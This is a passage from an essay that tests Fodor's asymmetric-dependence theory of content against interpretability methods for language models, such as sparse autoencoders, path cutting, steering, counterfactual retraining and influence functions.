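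To look for hedging, Chanin and colleagues trained autoencoders on Gemma 2's activations, added 64 features to each, and continued training. If an old feature had partly represented something that now had its own feature, the old one should shift along the new feature's direction. They measured how far this shift exceeded what random directions would produce, for autoencoders with between 128 and 65,536 features. The excess was largest in the small autoencoders and never reached zero. Absorption gets worse as autoencoders grow, so no size avoids both hedging and absorption.

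A "dog" feature from a small autoencoder might therefore respond weakly to kennels only because kennels had no feature of their own. The response would be regular, and an activation record would list it alongside any genuine confusion in the model. In the toy case with one feature, the record could not show whether the second signal activates the feature by itself, because that signal never occurred alone.

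### Features in networks that have learned nothing

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) asked how much of a feature's clean appearance is due to the language model's training. They compared trained models from the Pythia family, with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights, to versions whose weights were random. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of each version and sampled 100 features per autoencoder. A language model described each feature, and they scored the description by how well a language model could use it to tell correctly marked activations from incorrectly marked ones.

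In many settings, especially with the larger models, the random networks' features scored about as well as the trained networks'. As a control, Heap and colleagues replaced each token's vector with fresh random noise every time the token occurred, and the scores fell to near chance. A random network evidently preserves enough about its input for an autoencoder to find features with accurate labels, as long as each token gets the same vector every time.

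The features of random networks, however, were mostly active on one token or a few, in late layers as well as early ones. In trained networks, the features of later layers were active on a wider variety of tokens.

Under Fodor's synchronic restriction, a link in a random network counts as much as any other, even though the language model has learned nothing. But a feature that responds to only one token fails the robustness requirement and can't be in error, because it has no other triggers. On theories that derive content from learned functions, such a feature would have no content from the model's training.

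The control also strengthens the evidence from the Japanese passage. Random weights could easily yield a feature for the token "coff", but they would connect English and Japanese words for coffee only by chance, because what people use the words for is all that relates them. A feature that responds to both is therefore good evidence that the model learned something from text.

### A theory that needs only a count

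If activation records were enough to fix content, nobody would have to find out which link depends on which. Rupert (1999), in *The Best Test Theory of Extension*, proposes a theory of this kind. A symbol refers to whatever kind of thing triggers it most efficiently, and Rupert measures efficiency by a success rate:

success rate of K for S = (times that Ks caused S) ÷ (times that Ks caused any symbol at all)

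A kind can have the highest success rate for a symbol without being its most frequent cause. Rupert supposes that horses might cause only 5% of his "horse" tokenings, because most come from conversation and other thoughts. But when a horse makes him think of anything, he nearly always thinks "horse", so the success rate of horses is probably above 99%. Cows occasionally trigger "horse" in the dark, but they usually trigger "cow", so their rate is low. In a worked example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one kind triggers a symbol on four occasions out of six and another on three out of three, so the symbol means the second kind, although the first triggered it more often.

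Suppose a feature responds only to the letters "coff", and a researcher has 120 texts. Of the 100 about coffee, 60 use the word "coffee" and the other 40 use "espresso" or "latte" instead. Of the 20 about coffins, 19 use "coffin" and one uses "casket". At least one feature is active for every text, so the denominator of the fraction is the number of texts.

| Candidate | Texts | Feature active | Success rate |
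|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 100 | 60 | 0.60 |
| Coffins | 20 | 19 | 0.95 |
| Coffee or coffins | 120 | 79 | 0.66 |
| The letters "coff" | 79 | 79 | 1.00 |

Coffee accounts for most of the activations, but coffins have a higher success rate, because people have fewer other names for them. The simple disjunction *coffee or coffins* has a lower success rate than coffins alone. In general, a simple disjunction does worse than its more successful disjunct, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes from this that efficiency alone can rule out contents such as *dog or fox*. But efficiency can't rule out the more carefully chosen disjunction *coffee under the name "coffee", or coffins under the name "coffin"*, which has a success rate of 1.

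Rupert excludes such candidates by considering only natural kinds, the kinds that are useful to sciences other than psychology. In this example, the restriction removes coffins, which are artefacts, and presumably also the letters. Coffee then wins despite having the lowest rate in the table, because it is the only candidate left. Rupert meant the rule for a narrow class of symbols whose reference does not yet depend on the thinker's intentions, perhaps ones like an infant's symbol for an object. Many features that interest AI researchers, such as one for errors in computer code, do not concern anything Rupert would call a natural kind.

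Without the restriction, the letters win, and there is a general reason for this. In *Disjunction and Distality*, Roche and Sober study theories that fix content by probabilities alone. Suppose that dogs (D) can affect a symbol (S) only by way of some stimulus (R). Then

P(S | D) = P(R | D) × P(S | R) + P(not R | D) × P(S | not R).

The right-hand side is an average of P(S | R) and P(S | not R). Since the stimulus makes the symbol more likely, P(S | not R) is smaller than P(S | R), and the average cannot exceed P(S | R). The stimulus is therefore always at least as efficient as the dog. Roche and Sober tried eight rules, one of them close to Rupert's, and 240 combinations of them. Some solved the disjunction problem and some allowed for distant causes, but none did both.

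Fodor's clauses also favoured the letters in this case, so the two theories agree. They can disagree when foxes activate a "dog" feature. Suppose it is active for 90 of 100 texts about dogs and 5 of 50 about foxes. Under Rupert's rule, the feature means *dog*, because its success rate is 0.9 for dogs and 0.1 for foxes. Under Fodor's theory, it means *dog* only if the fox link depends on the dog link. If foxes could activate the feature independently of the dog link, it would mean *dog or fox*, however rarely they did so. Rupert also allows for disjunctive contents, but only when two or more kinds have roughly equal success rates well above the rest, as jadeite and nephrite would for "jade".

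Rupert's rule is far easier to apply, and its result for a rare trigger is often more natural. But its results depend on which texts a researcher counts. If the 120 texts had come from undertakers who prefer "casket", the success rate of coffins would have dropped below that of coffee without any change in the network.

### Two networks with the same record

Activation records and altered inputs can establish which links exist, and they can often show which property of a text causes an activation. They can't establish which link depends on which, because two networks can respond identically to every possible input and still differ in how one response depends on another.

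Let *d* be 1 if a text mentions a dog and 0 if it does not, and let *x* and *k* do the same for foxes and kennels. Each network has a dog unit, a fox unit and a feature *F*:

| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Fox unit | *x* | *x* |
| Dog unit | *d* + fox unit | *d* |
| *F* | Dog unit + *k* | Dog unit + fox unit + *k* |

In both networks, *F* equals *d* + *x* + *k* for every text. We therefore can't distinguish them by collecting activations, or by substituting synonyms, translating the text or changing the input in any other way. Rupert's rule must give the same result for both, because the counts are the same.

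If the dog unit stopped working, foxes would no longer activate *F* in the first network, because their only route to *F* runs through that unit, but they still would in the second. If the fox unit stopped working, dogs would still activate *F* in both networks. When the links are broken this way, the fox link depends asymmetrically on the dog link in the first network, and the two links are independent in the second. Breaking the links at other points might give different results, as with the cow and the horse, but finding any such difference between the networks requires looking at the wiring or interfering with it.

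## Interventions inside the network: ablation, path cutting and steering

The simplest way to interfere with a feature is to remove it, but this cannot test Fodor's theory because it breaks every link at once, whichever link depended on which. Setting the weight to 0 in the one-unit network has the same effect. Similarly, a surgeon who destroyed the part of a woman's brain that serves as her symbol for cows would not learn whether horses had triggered it only because cows did.

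*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes the use of a representation from its formation, and ablation tests its use. Fodor's theory is about how text activates a feature, so an experimenter has to leave the feature working and interfere with the routes that lead to it.

### Cutting one route at a time

Suppose that passages about dogs and passages about foxes both activate a feature *F*. A test of asymmetric dependence would go as follows.

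1. Collect passages about each animal that activate *F* in the intact network, in pairs that match in everything but the animal.
2. For each animal, trace the connections upstream of *F* that contribute to its activity on those passages.
3. Cut the dog route by giving its connections the signals they would carry for a neutral passage, such as one about a teapot. (Setting them to zero could put the network into a state that no text produces.)
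4. Confirm that dogs no longer activate *F*, and that random cuts of the same size do not silence it.
5. With the dog route still cut, run the passages about foxes.
6. Undo the cut, cut the fox route, confirm that foxes no longer activate *F*, and run the passages about dogs.

| | With the fox route cut, dogs still activate *F* | With the fox route cut, dogs no longer activate *F* |
|---|---|---|
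| **With the dog route cut, foxes no longer activate *F*** | The fox link depends on the dog link only. *F* means *dog*, and its responses to foxes are errors. | Each link depends on the other. Either the cuts hit a stage that both routes share, or the network cannot tell the animals apart. |
| **With the dog route cut, foxes still activate *F*** | Neither link depends on the other. *F* means *dog or fox*. | The dog link depends on the fox link only. *F* means *fox*, and its responses to dogs are errors. |

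These readings assume that *F* has no other triggers. They also depend on where the experimenter makes the cuts, as they did for the cow and the horse. The first of the two small networks with identical records, in which foxes activate *F* only through the dog unit, seems to belong in the top left cell if the experimenter disables whole units. But if the experimenter cuts only the connection that brings the word "dog" into the dog unit, foxes still activate *F*, and the two links look independent. A rule against cutting where the network reads the word would restore the asymmetry, but it would fail if someone inserted a unit that copied the signal for "dog" and passed it on.

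A fairer rule is to consider every possible cut and check, for each link, whether any cut breaks it and spares the other. If some cut stops passages about foxes but not passages about dogs from activating *F*, and no cut does the reverse, the fox link depends asymmetrically on the dog link. The small network fails this test, but others would pass it. In one such network, *F* has one route from descriptions of appearance and another from descriptions of barking and fetching, and either is enough to activate it. The passages about dogs describe both, and the passages about foxes describe only appearance.

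| Route cut | Dogs | Foxes |
|---|---|---|
| None | Active | Active |
| Appearance | Active | Silent |
| Barking and fetching | Active | Active |
| Both | Silent | Silent |

No cut can stop dogs from activating *F* without also stopping foxes, because every route from foxes to *F* is also available to dogs. Inserting extra units along these routes would not change this. This is close to the case Fodor described, in which people mistake foxes for dogs.

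Few features in a language model are likely to pass such a strict test. If the word "fox" had even a weak independent route to *F*, a cut could stop dogs from activating *F* while foxes still did, so an experimenter would have to use passages that describe a fox without naming it. In both small networks, kennels activate *F* through a direct connection that still works however the dog route is damaged. Under the dependence clause, one such independent trigger is enough to keep *F* from meeting the conditions for meaning *dog*. A cut inside the network also can't separate dogs from the words through which dogs affect it, so the word remains a candidate for *F*'s content alongside the animal.

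### Shared layers and backup routes

Language models process every text through the same early layers. A cut there may stop *F* from responding to both dogs and foxes only because the network can no longer process the passage, and this can be mistaken for mutual dependence. A blindfold would likewise stop both cows and horses from triggering "cow". The experimenter can check for this by measuring features unrelated to animals. If a feature for ships also stops responding to ships, the cut was too early or too broad.

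Backup routes cause the opposite mistake. An experimenter who cuts one of two dog routes and sees no change in *F* may wrongly conclude that the route did nothing. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, compares such routes to a grease fire and a lightning strike that burn down a house at the same time. Preventing only one would not have saved the house, but both were causes. This redundancy is common in trained networks, partly because some training methods encourage it. Dropout, for example, switches off random units during training, so the network learns not to rely on any one of them.

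Yetman answers that researchers, unlike investigators of a real fire, can rerun the same event with a different cause missing each time. This works well for a few routes. But with 20 connections that might matter, there are 2²⁰ (about a million) possible combinations to cut, and a model has far more than 20 connections. In practice an experimenter will test a small sample of these combinations, and failing to find one that stops the response to dogs but not to foxes will be weak evidence that none exists.

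Some backup routes might become active only when the main route fails. If foxes still activated *F* through such a route after the cut, the fox link would have survived on Fodor's synchronic reading. The experiment would not have created a new link. It leaves the weights unchanged, so the intact network already had the disposition to respond this way.

### Circuits in real models

The methods that come closest to this design had other purposes. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, traced how features affect one another and the output in two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. They measured the effect of a feature *a* on some number *m* that the model computes:

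effect of *a* = *m*(clean text, with *a* set to its value on the altered text) − *m*(clean text)

For example, the clean text might be "The teacher" and the altered text "The teachers", with *m* measuring how strongly the model prefers "are" to "is". If giving one feature its value from the plural text shifts the model towards "are", that feature carries some of the information about grammatical number. Running the model once for every feature would take too long, so Marks and colleagues estimated the effects from the rate at which *m* changes as *a* changes. They estimated the effects of connections between features in the same way. Since *m* can be any number in the computation, an experimenter could use the activity of a "dog" feature as *m* and trace the routes that lead to it.

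On several kinds of subject–verb agreement, about 100 features and error terms accounted for most of Pythia's performance, whereas the same method needed around 1,500 neurons to account for half of it. For Gemma the figures were about 500 and 50,000. This comparison makes the features look more efficient than they are, because each error term contains everything that a sparse autoencoder failed to reconstruct at one place in the model. When the researchers removed the error terms in the residual stream, the main channel that carries information from layer to layer, the model's performance collapsed. Removing every dog-related feature could therefore still leave a path through the error terms.

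The circuits also contain pathways that separate after a shared first step. To complete "The girls that the teacher sees", both models first detect that "girls" is plural. One pathway then promotes plural verbs in general, while another uses features that detect clause boundaries to carry the number information to the end of the clause. Damage to number detection would affect both pathways, whereas damage to the boundary features would mainly affect the second. The researchers examined small circuits by hand, with 86 nodes in Pythia and 223 in Gemma, and each accounted for only about a fifth of the model's performance.

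In another experiment, Marks and colleagues cut one route and tested the other. They trained classifiers on biographies of male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted the correct answer just as well as profession. They then inspected the features the classifiers relied on and removed those they judged irrelevant to profession, 55 of 67 in Pythia and 43 of 46 in Gemma. The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The figures below show the percentage of answers that matched each person's profession and the percentage that matched their gender, with 50 expected by chance in each case.

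| | Pythia, profession | Pythia, gender | Gemma, profession | Gemma, gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 67.7 | 81.9 |
| Random features removed | 61.8 | 87.5 | 67.3 | 82.3 |
| Irrelevant features removed | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 51.5 |
| The same, then retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 95.0 | 52.4 |

In Fodor's terms, the classifier's answer "nurse" had two triggers, being a nurse and being a woman. Removing the gender features nearly eliminated the effect of being a woman but left the effect of being a nurse, as conditional (b) requires if the answer means *nurse*. The third row is the relevant one because retraining changes the classifier's dispositions.

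Testing conditional (a) would require the reverse cut, removing the features for profession and checking whether women's biographies still produce the answer "nurse". Marks and colleagues were trying to remove a bias, so they didn't need that result. The original answers matched gender much more often than profession, so the gender link would probably have survived, in which case the two links would be independent. The experiment also relied on people's judgements of what each feature was about. A test of Fodor's theory would have to select features without such judgements, perhaps by their effects alone.

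Causal abstraction tests a hypothesis about the mechanism instead of searching for one. A researcher draws a simple causal diagram, matches each of its variables to some part of the network, and checks whether changing that part has the effect the diagram predicts. In one diagram, dogs and foxes both switch on a variable *D*, and only *D* activates *F*. In another, each animal activates *F* through a separate variable. To decide between them, the researcher runs a passage about foxes but sets the part matched to *D* to the value it has for a passage about teapots. If *F* does not activate, the first diagram fits better.

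This is a good way to compare rival wirings, but it moves the disjunction problem from *F* to *D*, because the labels in the diagram don't affect its predictions. A researcher who calls *D* "takes the animal for a dog" could call it "sees a dog or a fox" instead and every prediction would stay the same, although the response to foxes is an error on the first description and correct on the second.

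More recent work has made researchers more careful about what such experiments establish. Joshi and colleagues argue that ablating a circuit shows how that particular ablation affects behaviour on the prompts tested, not that the behaviour has a unique location in the network. They cite circuits that proved brittle when the inputs changed. Such brittleness matters for Fodor's links, which have to cover texts that nobody has tried.

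Sparse shift autoencoders can help find better candidates to cut. They learn from pairs of texts that differ in a few unknown respects, and under stated assumptions they provably recover the concepts that vary, apart from their order and scale. But they cannot separate two concepts that always change together in the data. To find separate routes for dogs and kennels, an experimenter would need pairs in which only one of them changed.

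### Erasing and correcting grammatical number

Researchers were already intervening on what language models encode about syntax before sparse autoencoders became common. Grammatical number was convenient to study because the right answer is rarely in doubt. For example, "the keys to the cabinet" takes "are". Millière and Buckner cite a 2022 study in which Lasri and colleagues erased information about number from a model's activations and found that its subject–verb agreement got worse. One widely used erasure method trains a linear classifier to read number off the activations, removes the direction the classifier uses, and repeats this until no linear classifier can read number. As a control, Elazar and colleagues removed equally many random directions.

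Other interventions rewrite the information. The researcher runs the network on a sentence with a singular subject, changes its internal state to what it would be if the subject were plural, and checks whether the verb changes to match. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, treats these counterfactual interventions as a separate source of evidence from probing. Like ablation, both erasing and rewriting test only whether the network uses the information.

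Erasing information can also mislead researchers about what the model is using. Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* imagines a model that correctly prefers "waves" to "wave" in "The man with the children ___ at us". A researcher erases information about grammatical number from the model's activations, and the model becomes unsure which verb to use. But the same activations may also encode which noun is the subject, and if the edit scrambled that too, the result does not show that the model was using number. Harding therefore requires an edit to leave the readings of probes for other properties roughly unchanged. According to Williams and colleagues, Harding argues that the repeated-removal method cannot distinguish the content a researcher has in mind from a confounding one.

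Harding's requirement belongs to a general set of three criteria, called information, use and misrepresentation. Under these criteria, a pattern of activations represents a property if the pattern carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform a task, and the pattern could in principle misrepresent the property. Harding presents the criteria as building blocks for a theory, not as a complete definition.

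A probe shows that a network contains information only if it succeeds on inputs it was not trained on. Showing that the network uses the information requires reducing it and finding that the output gets worse in the expected way. For example, if a model gave "is" a probability of 99% before the edit and then divides its probability evenly between "is" and "are", it was using information about grammatical number. If it instead gives "was" a high probability, the edit has disturbed something else.

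Millière and Buckner give an example of the test for misrepresentation. A model wrongly predicts a plural verb for a sentence with a singular subject, and a probe classifies the model's internal state as plural. The researcher then changes the state to singular without altering other information, and the model predicts a singular verb. This is good evidence that the wrong internal state caused the wrong verb.

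The test shows that a state inside the model can be wrong, which an ablation cannot show. But it works only because the researcher already knows what the state is supposed to track. Millière and Buckner say that a theory of content has to supply that standard, and that without it the test cannot distinguish a representation from a link in a causal chain. Harding stipulates the task and the true labels, and accepts that representation is then relative to the task.

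Fodor wanted the theory to supply the standard, and that difference matters once the labels are in dispute. Suppose a third of a model's texts concern dogs, a third foxes and a third neither, and *F* is active for all the dog and fox texts and no others. *F* then carries about 0.25 bits of information about whether a text concerns a dog, and 0.92 bits about whether it concerns a dog or a fox. Both candidate contents satisfy the information criterion, and "dog or fox" scores higher.

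Correcting the feature does not decide between the two contents either, because the task determines what counts as an improvement. Suppose the model calls a fox a dog, and silencing *F* makes it say "fox". If the task is to name the animal, the output has improved, so *F* misrepresented the fox as a dog. If the task is to warn farmers about animals that chase chickens, *F* may have been correctly active, and silencing it could make the output worse.

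Probes rightly rely on a weaker notion of information than Dretske's. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out that if a state always carried the information it represents in Dretske's sense, it could never misrepresent anything. The probe's measure is a statistical average, so it allows for individual errors but does not determine which cases are errors.

Yetman accepts versions of the criteria for information and use but drops the one for misrepresentation. Harding included it because correct representation should explain a system's successes and incorrect representation its failures. Yetman replies that neither explains anything without the procedure that uses the representation. A driver who holds a perfect map of Toronto upside down will get lost every time, while one whose map is wrong about everything except the highways will do very well by staying on them. Yetman therefore sees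 no need for a misrepresentation criterion when deciding whether something is a representation at all. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) also treats the criterion as redundant for its purpose of identifying beliefs.

Yetman is right that an inaccurate map can be useful and an accurate one useless. But the second driver's map is wrong about the side streets only because it is a map of Toronto. If its content were whatever the driver successfully used it for, it would be an accurate map of the highways. We can look for representations without testing for misrepresentation, but the example still assumes that what the map represents differs from what it gets right. Yetman leaves open what language models represent, which is the question Fodor's theory addresses.

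### Triggers that bypass the input

Steering activates a feature regardless of the input text. In an experiment that Yetman describes, researchers held a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet at ten times its original activation. The model mentioned the bridge where it otherwise would not have, and even identified itself as the bridge. When they similarly steered a feature for brain sciences, the model named neuroscience instead of physics as the most interesting science. These results are good evidence of what the features do once they are active.

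Steering is a problem for a theory about what activates a feature. An experimenter could cut every route from the text to the bridge feature and still turn the feature on directly, so the link from steering to the feature doesn't depend on any other link. But the dependence clause requires the link from every other actual trigger to depend on the link from the bridge. A feature that someone has steered therefore seems not to meet the conditions for meaning *Golden Gate Bridge*.

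Adams and Aizawa raised the same objection about brains in 1994. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a well-placed microelectrode or a drug could produce almost any brain event. The law that such an electrode causes "dog" does not depend on the law that dogs cause "dog". If nearly every mental symbol has a trigger of this kind, the dependence clause is rarely or never satisfied, and the theory has little to do with actual minds.

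Fodor's 1990 clauses cover only actual causes, so electrodes seem to raise a problem only for the few brains in which surgeons have put them. For those patients, the theory implies that thoughts about dogs could lose their content after one session with an electrode. The result is stranger for networks, because people can copy them exactly. If a researcher steered one copy and left the other alone, the conditions could hold for the feature in the unsteered copy and fail for the same feature in the steered one, although both copies would respond identically to every text. That is hard to accept for anyone who agrees with Fodor that counterfactuals are what matter for content. If possible causes count too, the conditions fail for both copies.

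Rival theories can exclude electrodes more easily, on the grounds that responding to electrodes is not the function of "dog" or that conditions with an electrode in the brain are not normal. Fodor had rejected both kinds of theory, so he would need another reason to exclude such triggers.

A defender of Fodor could reply that no relevant law connects steering with the feature. In networks, steering means setting the feature's activation to a high value, and "setting the feature high makes it high" sounds more like a tautology than a law of nature. But researchers can also steer a feature indirectly, by activating other units that feed into it, and the resulting connection is not a tautology. It is also more reliable than any connection between the bridge and the feature, because it holds for every text. The defender would therefore have to say that the law exists but is irrelevant, perhaps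 because it is not a psychological law. If psychological laws are those that connect states by virtue of their contents, this reply assumes what the theory was supposed to explain.

A better reply is to count only triggers that act through the system's normal input. Steered activations could still have content, because the symbol would get its meaning from its links to the input and keep that meaning whatever triggered it, just as "cow" still means cow when a thought about platypuses sets it off. But it is hard to say what "normal" means. For people, a list of the sense organs would exclude cochlear implants, which stimulate the auditory nerve with electrodes. Yet a deaf person who hears a dog through one is surely thinking about a dog. The implant differs from the surgeon's electrode because it conveys what is happening outside, but a defender of this reply would have to explain "conveys"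 without mentioning meaning.

The restriction is much easier to state for a language model. Text enters at one place, as a sequence of tokens, so one can count only the triggers that affect a feature by changing that sequence. This rule is defined by the network's wiring, without reference to content. It excludes steering, direct or indirect, but not every trigger that seems wild. A search program might find a meaningless string of characters that activates the "dog" feature through the normal input. Researchers could at least use path cutting to test whether the string's link to the feature depends on the link from dogs.

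The rule can also exclude too much. Suppose engineers attach a camera to the model and write a program that switches on the "dog" feature directly whenever a dog appears. The feature would then have a better connection with dogs than text ever gave it, but the rule would not count that connection because it bypasses the text. One could extend the rule to include the camera, on the grounds that the engineers installed it to inform the model about dogs, but the feature's content would then depend on what the engineers intended.

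## Retraining on altered data

Path cutting breaks a link in a trained network. Researchers can also prevent a link from forming by changing the training texts. In counterfactual training, they train matched models on data that differ in one respect, to see how that difference affects the models.

Suppose that passages about foxes activate a feature labeled "dog" in a language model. A researcher could train one model on a full corpus, a second on the corpus without texts about dogs, and a third on the corpus without texts that confuse foxes with dogs, such as stories in which a walker takes a fox for a stray dog. Control models would train on corpora with random deletions of the same size. All the models start from the same random weights and receive the texts they share in the same order. Other texts replace the deleted ones, so each model learns from the same amount of text. The researcher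 then finds the feature that corresponds to "dog" in each model and runs the same passages about dogs and foxes through every model.

| Corpus | If the fox link depends on the dog link | If the links are independent |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Dogs and foxes activate the feature | Dogs and foxes activate the feature |
| Without texts about dogs | Foxes do not activate it | Foxes still activate it |
| Without texts that confuse foxes with dogs | Dogs still activate it, foxes do not | Both still activate it |

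Careless filtering alone can produce the result in the middle column. A story in which someone mistakes a fox for a dog also mentions dogs, so a filter that removes every mention of dogs removes such stories too. If the model learned the fox link from those stories, it will lose that link along with the dog link, however the network is organised. The filtered corpus therefore has to keep these stories, including their mentions of dogs.

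### Experiments on grammar

The closest experiments concern grammar. *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena* (Misra and Mahowald, 2024) studied phrases like "a beautiful five days", in which "a" goes with a plural noun. The corpus of 100 million tokens contained 2,448 of these phrases, in about 0.02% of its utterances. Models trained on the full corpus scored a correct phrase above all four of its corrupted versions in about 70% of test items. Models trained without any of these phrases did so in 47%, where guessing would give 6.25%.

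These models must have learned the pattern from something else. Misra and Mahowald removed several possible sources in turn, including phrases like "a few days" and sentences that treat a plural amount as singular, such as "Five miles is a long way to go". Each of these two removals lowered the probability that models trained without the rare phrase assigned to it, and random deletions could not account for the drop. The same removals had much less effect when the corpus still contained the rare phrase.

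That difference suggests a problem for the three-model design, because a model that loses one source of evidence can learn the same thing from another. The main experiments also tested for support in only one direction. Phrases like "a few days" helped models learn phrases like "a beautiful five days", but they were over twenty times as common, and common phrases have more chances to support rare ones than the reverse. An asymmetry between dogs and foxes could likewise come from how often people write about each.

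*Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) builds on another experiment from 2024, in which Patil and colleagues deleted the direct examples of one grammatical phenomenon at a time from a Wikipedia corpus. The deletions had modest effects, and models trained on the remaining text generally still learned the phenomenon. This showed that other sentences must be helping, but not which ones.

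To find them, Dai and colleagues used influence functions, which estimate how removing one training sentence would change some quantity *f* that depends on the model's weights:

change in *f* ≈ (1/*N*) **q**ᵀ**H**⁻¹**g**

Here *N* is the number of training sentences, **g** is the gradient of the model's error on the sentence, **q** is the gradient of *f*, and **H** describes the curvature of the average error. In this study, *f* measured how weakly a model preferred grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones. For each of 15 phenomena, the researchers removed the 60,000 most influential sentences that were not direct examples of it, about 2.5% of the corpus. They then retrained the models from the same initial weights and with the same data order.

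Deleting the influential sentences lowered accuracy more than a matched random deletion did, for every phenomenon and in all five models. The extra drop ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. For reflexive pronouns that must agree with a subject containing a relative clause, the influential sentences included "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", which has no relative clause. For the five phenomena with enough direct examples to compare, deleting 60,000 direct examples at random lowered accuracy less than deleting the indirect evidence did.

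The training texts that most affect a "dog" feature may not be the ones that mention dogs. Influence functions could help find them by ranking texts by their estimated effect on a chosen quantity *f*. If *f* were the feature's average activity on passages about foxes, the ranking would identify the texts that contributed most to the link between foxes and the feature. A second ranking for dogs would show how far the same texts contributed to both links.

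Dai and colleagues also measured how each deletion affected the other phenomena. Deleting a phenomenon's own evidence lowered its score by a median of 11.4 points, compared with 0.3 for deleting another phenomenon's evidence. When the evidence deleted was another phenomenon's, the average loss was 2.2 points if the two belonged to the same grammatical category and 0.4 if they did not. These averages combine the effect of deleting the first phenomenon's evidence on the second with the reverse effect. A test of asymmetry would have to compare the two effects for each pair.

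The evidence that the deletions matter is good, because the controls had sentences of the same length and similar word frequency. The evidence is weaker for well-established abilities, because the largest drops mostly came where the models had already done badly. Nobody checked by hand how many direct examples had slipped past the filters. The study measured the models' preferences, not what activated their internal features. The 270 retraining runs and the rest of the validation took about 5,700 GPU hours, even though the models had only 67 million weights.

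### Tracing a component to its data

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, applied influence functions to components inside a model. They studied induction heads, which help a model continue a repeated pattern. If B followed A earlier in the text, an induction head makes B more likely after the next A. They took *f* to be a measure of how well a head did this, and considered only the head's own weights. The most influential texts were highly repetitive, and included XML files, mathematical typesetting code and strings of gibberish.

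In Pythia models with 14 to 160 million weights, the researchers blocked learning from the most influential texts, at most 10% of the total, during the period when induction heads form. The heads formed later or more weakly, while blocking random texts had almost no effect. Repeating the influential texts made the heads form sooner. But the scores eventually converged, and the heads still developed to some extent when the researchers blocked learning from 95% of the texts in that period.

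The heads would have seemed to depend on the repetitive texts in an early comparison of these models, but not in a later one. A comparison of "dog" features would have the same problem, so it should continue until the features stop changing. Chen and colleagues also applied the method to a few sparse autoencoder features and found suitable-looking texts, such as mathematical notation for a feature that responds to it, but they present these only as preliminary examples.

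According to *Deep Ignorance* (2025), filtering the training data gives models with downloadable weights a safeguard that resists tampering. If a filtered model is hard to teach the missing material later, that is some reason to think it lacks the relevant links rather than merely suppressing them.

### Why a link formed and what it depends on now

All these results are only indirect evidence about Fodor's theory because of his synchronic restriction, which limits the theory to how links depend on each other now. Retraining shows what a link needed in order to form, but his theory is about what would happen to an existing link if another failed. For example, a child who learned "aardvark" from pictures needed the pictures to learn it, but Fodor denied that her symbol means *aardvark picture*.

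Retraining a network on altered data and intervening on the finished network can give different answers, and the difference can go in either direction. Suppose that passages about kennels first activate a "dog" feature only because they also mention dogs, and that the network later develops a direct connection from the word "kennel" to that feature. Without texts about dogs, the kennel connection would never have formed, so retraining would show that it depends on the dog connection. But that dependence no longer exists in the finished network, where the kennel connection still works after an experimenter cuts the dog connection.

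Suppose that, in the finished network, foxes activate the feature only through a unit for dogs. Cutting at that unit breaks both the fox link and the dog link. But if the corpus had contained no texts about dogs, training might have built a separate route for foxes, as Misra and Mahowald's models learned a phrase from other evidence when its own examples were missing. Retraining would then show the fox link to be independent of the dog link, even though it depends on the dog link in the original network.

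Retraining can still help check the results of path cutting. If foxes never activate the feature in a network retrained without dog texts, and also fail to activate it when the dog route is cut, the second result is less likely to be due to a badly chosen cut. If the two tests disagree, the path-cutting result takes priority under Fodor's theory.

### Finding the same feature in another model

Conditionals (a) and (b) each concern a single symbol that exists in both the actual and the counterfactual situation. Within a single network, a researcher can identify the feature and keep it fixed. Retraining produces another network, so some fact must determine which of its features is the counterpart of "dog".

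Matching features by what activates them can decide the result in advance. Suppose the original feature is active on 90% of passages about dogs and 30% of passages about foxes. The model trained without the confusing stories has two candidates. Feature A is active on 90% of the dog passages and none of the fox passages, and feature B is active on 80% of the dog passages and 30% of the fox passages. B is the closer match, so the fox link appears to remain. But if only A has the original feature's effect on the output, such as making "barked" more likely, matching by effects would select A, and the fox link would appear to be gone.

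A researcher can reduce this problem by leaving foxes out of the matching and using only dog passages and effects. That works for conditional (b), where dogs remain in the corpus. For conditional (a), hardly any texts about dogs remain, and a model trained on so little text about dogs or barking may have no counterpart to the original feature. Foxes then fail to activate the feature only because it doesn't exist, and nothing else can activate it either. In that case the test is no better than ablation, which also breaks every link at once.

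Researchers who compare checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training, have a partial solution. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, point out that separately trained sparse autoencoders do not have directly comparable features. They used a crosscoder, which learns one set of features for several models together:

**f** = ReLU(**W**₁**x**₁ + **W**₂**x**₂ + … + **b**)

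The vectors **x**₁, **x**₂ and so on are the models' activations on the same text, each **W** is a table of learned weights, and **f** lists the activity of the shared features. A separate set of weights for each model reconstructs that model's activations from **f**. For each feature, Bayazit and colleagues estimated how much removing it would harm a checkpoint's choice of verb, and compared these estimates across checkpoints.

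They applied this to three models with about a billion weights each. In Pythia-1B, accuracy on subject–verb agreement rose from near chance after 128 million tokens of training to above 90% after 4 billion. A feature for the singular noun "woman" had 55% of its total importance at 1 billion tokens, 10% at 4 billion and 34% at 286 billion. A feature for plural nouns that denote people was almost unimportant at 1 billion and most important at 4 billion. Many early features responded to pieces of words, and later ones to broader grammatical classes.

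*Learning to Read Out* (2026) gives further evidence that one set of features can cover a whole training run. It concerns the last stage of a model, which turns activations into predictions. For a small Pythia model, a single sparse dictionary explained nearly as much of the variation at each of 32 checkpoints as a separate autoencoder did, to within 0.1 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The dictionary also used a smaller share of its features at a time, 1.9–3.5% compared with 11–14% for the autoencoders.

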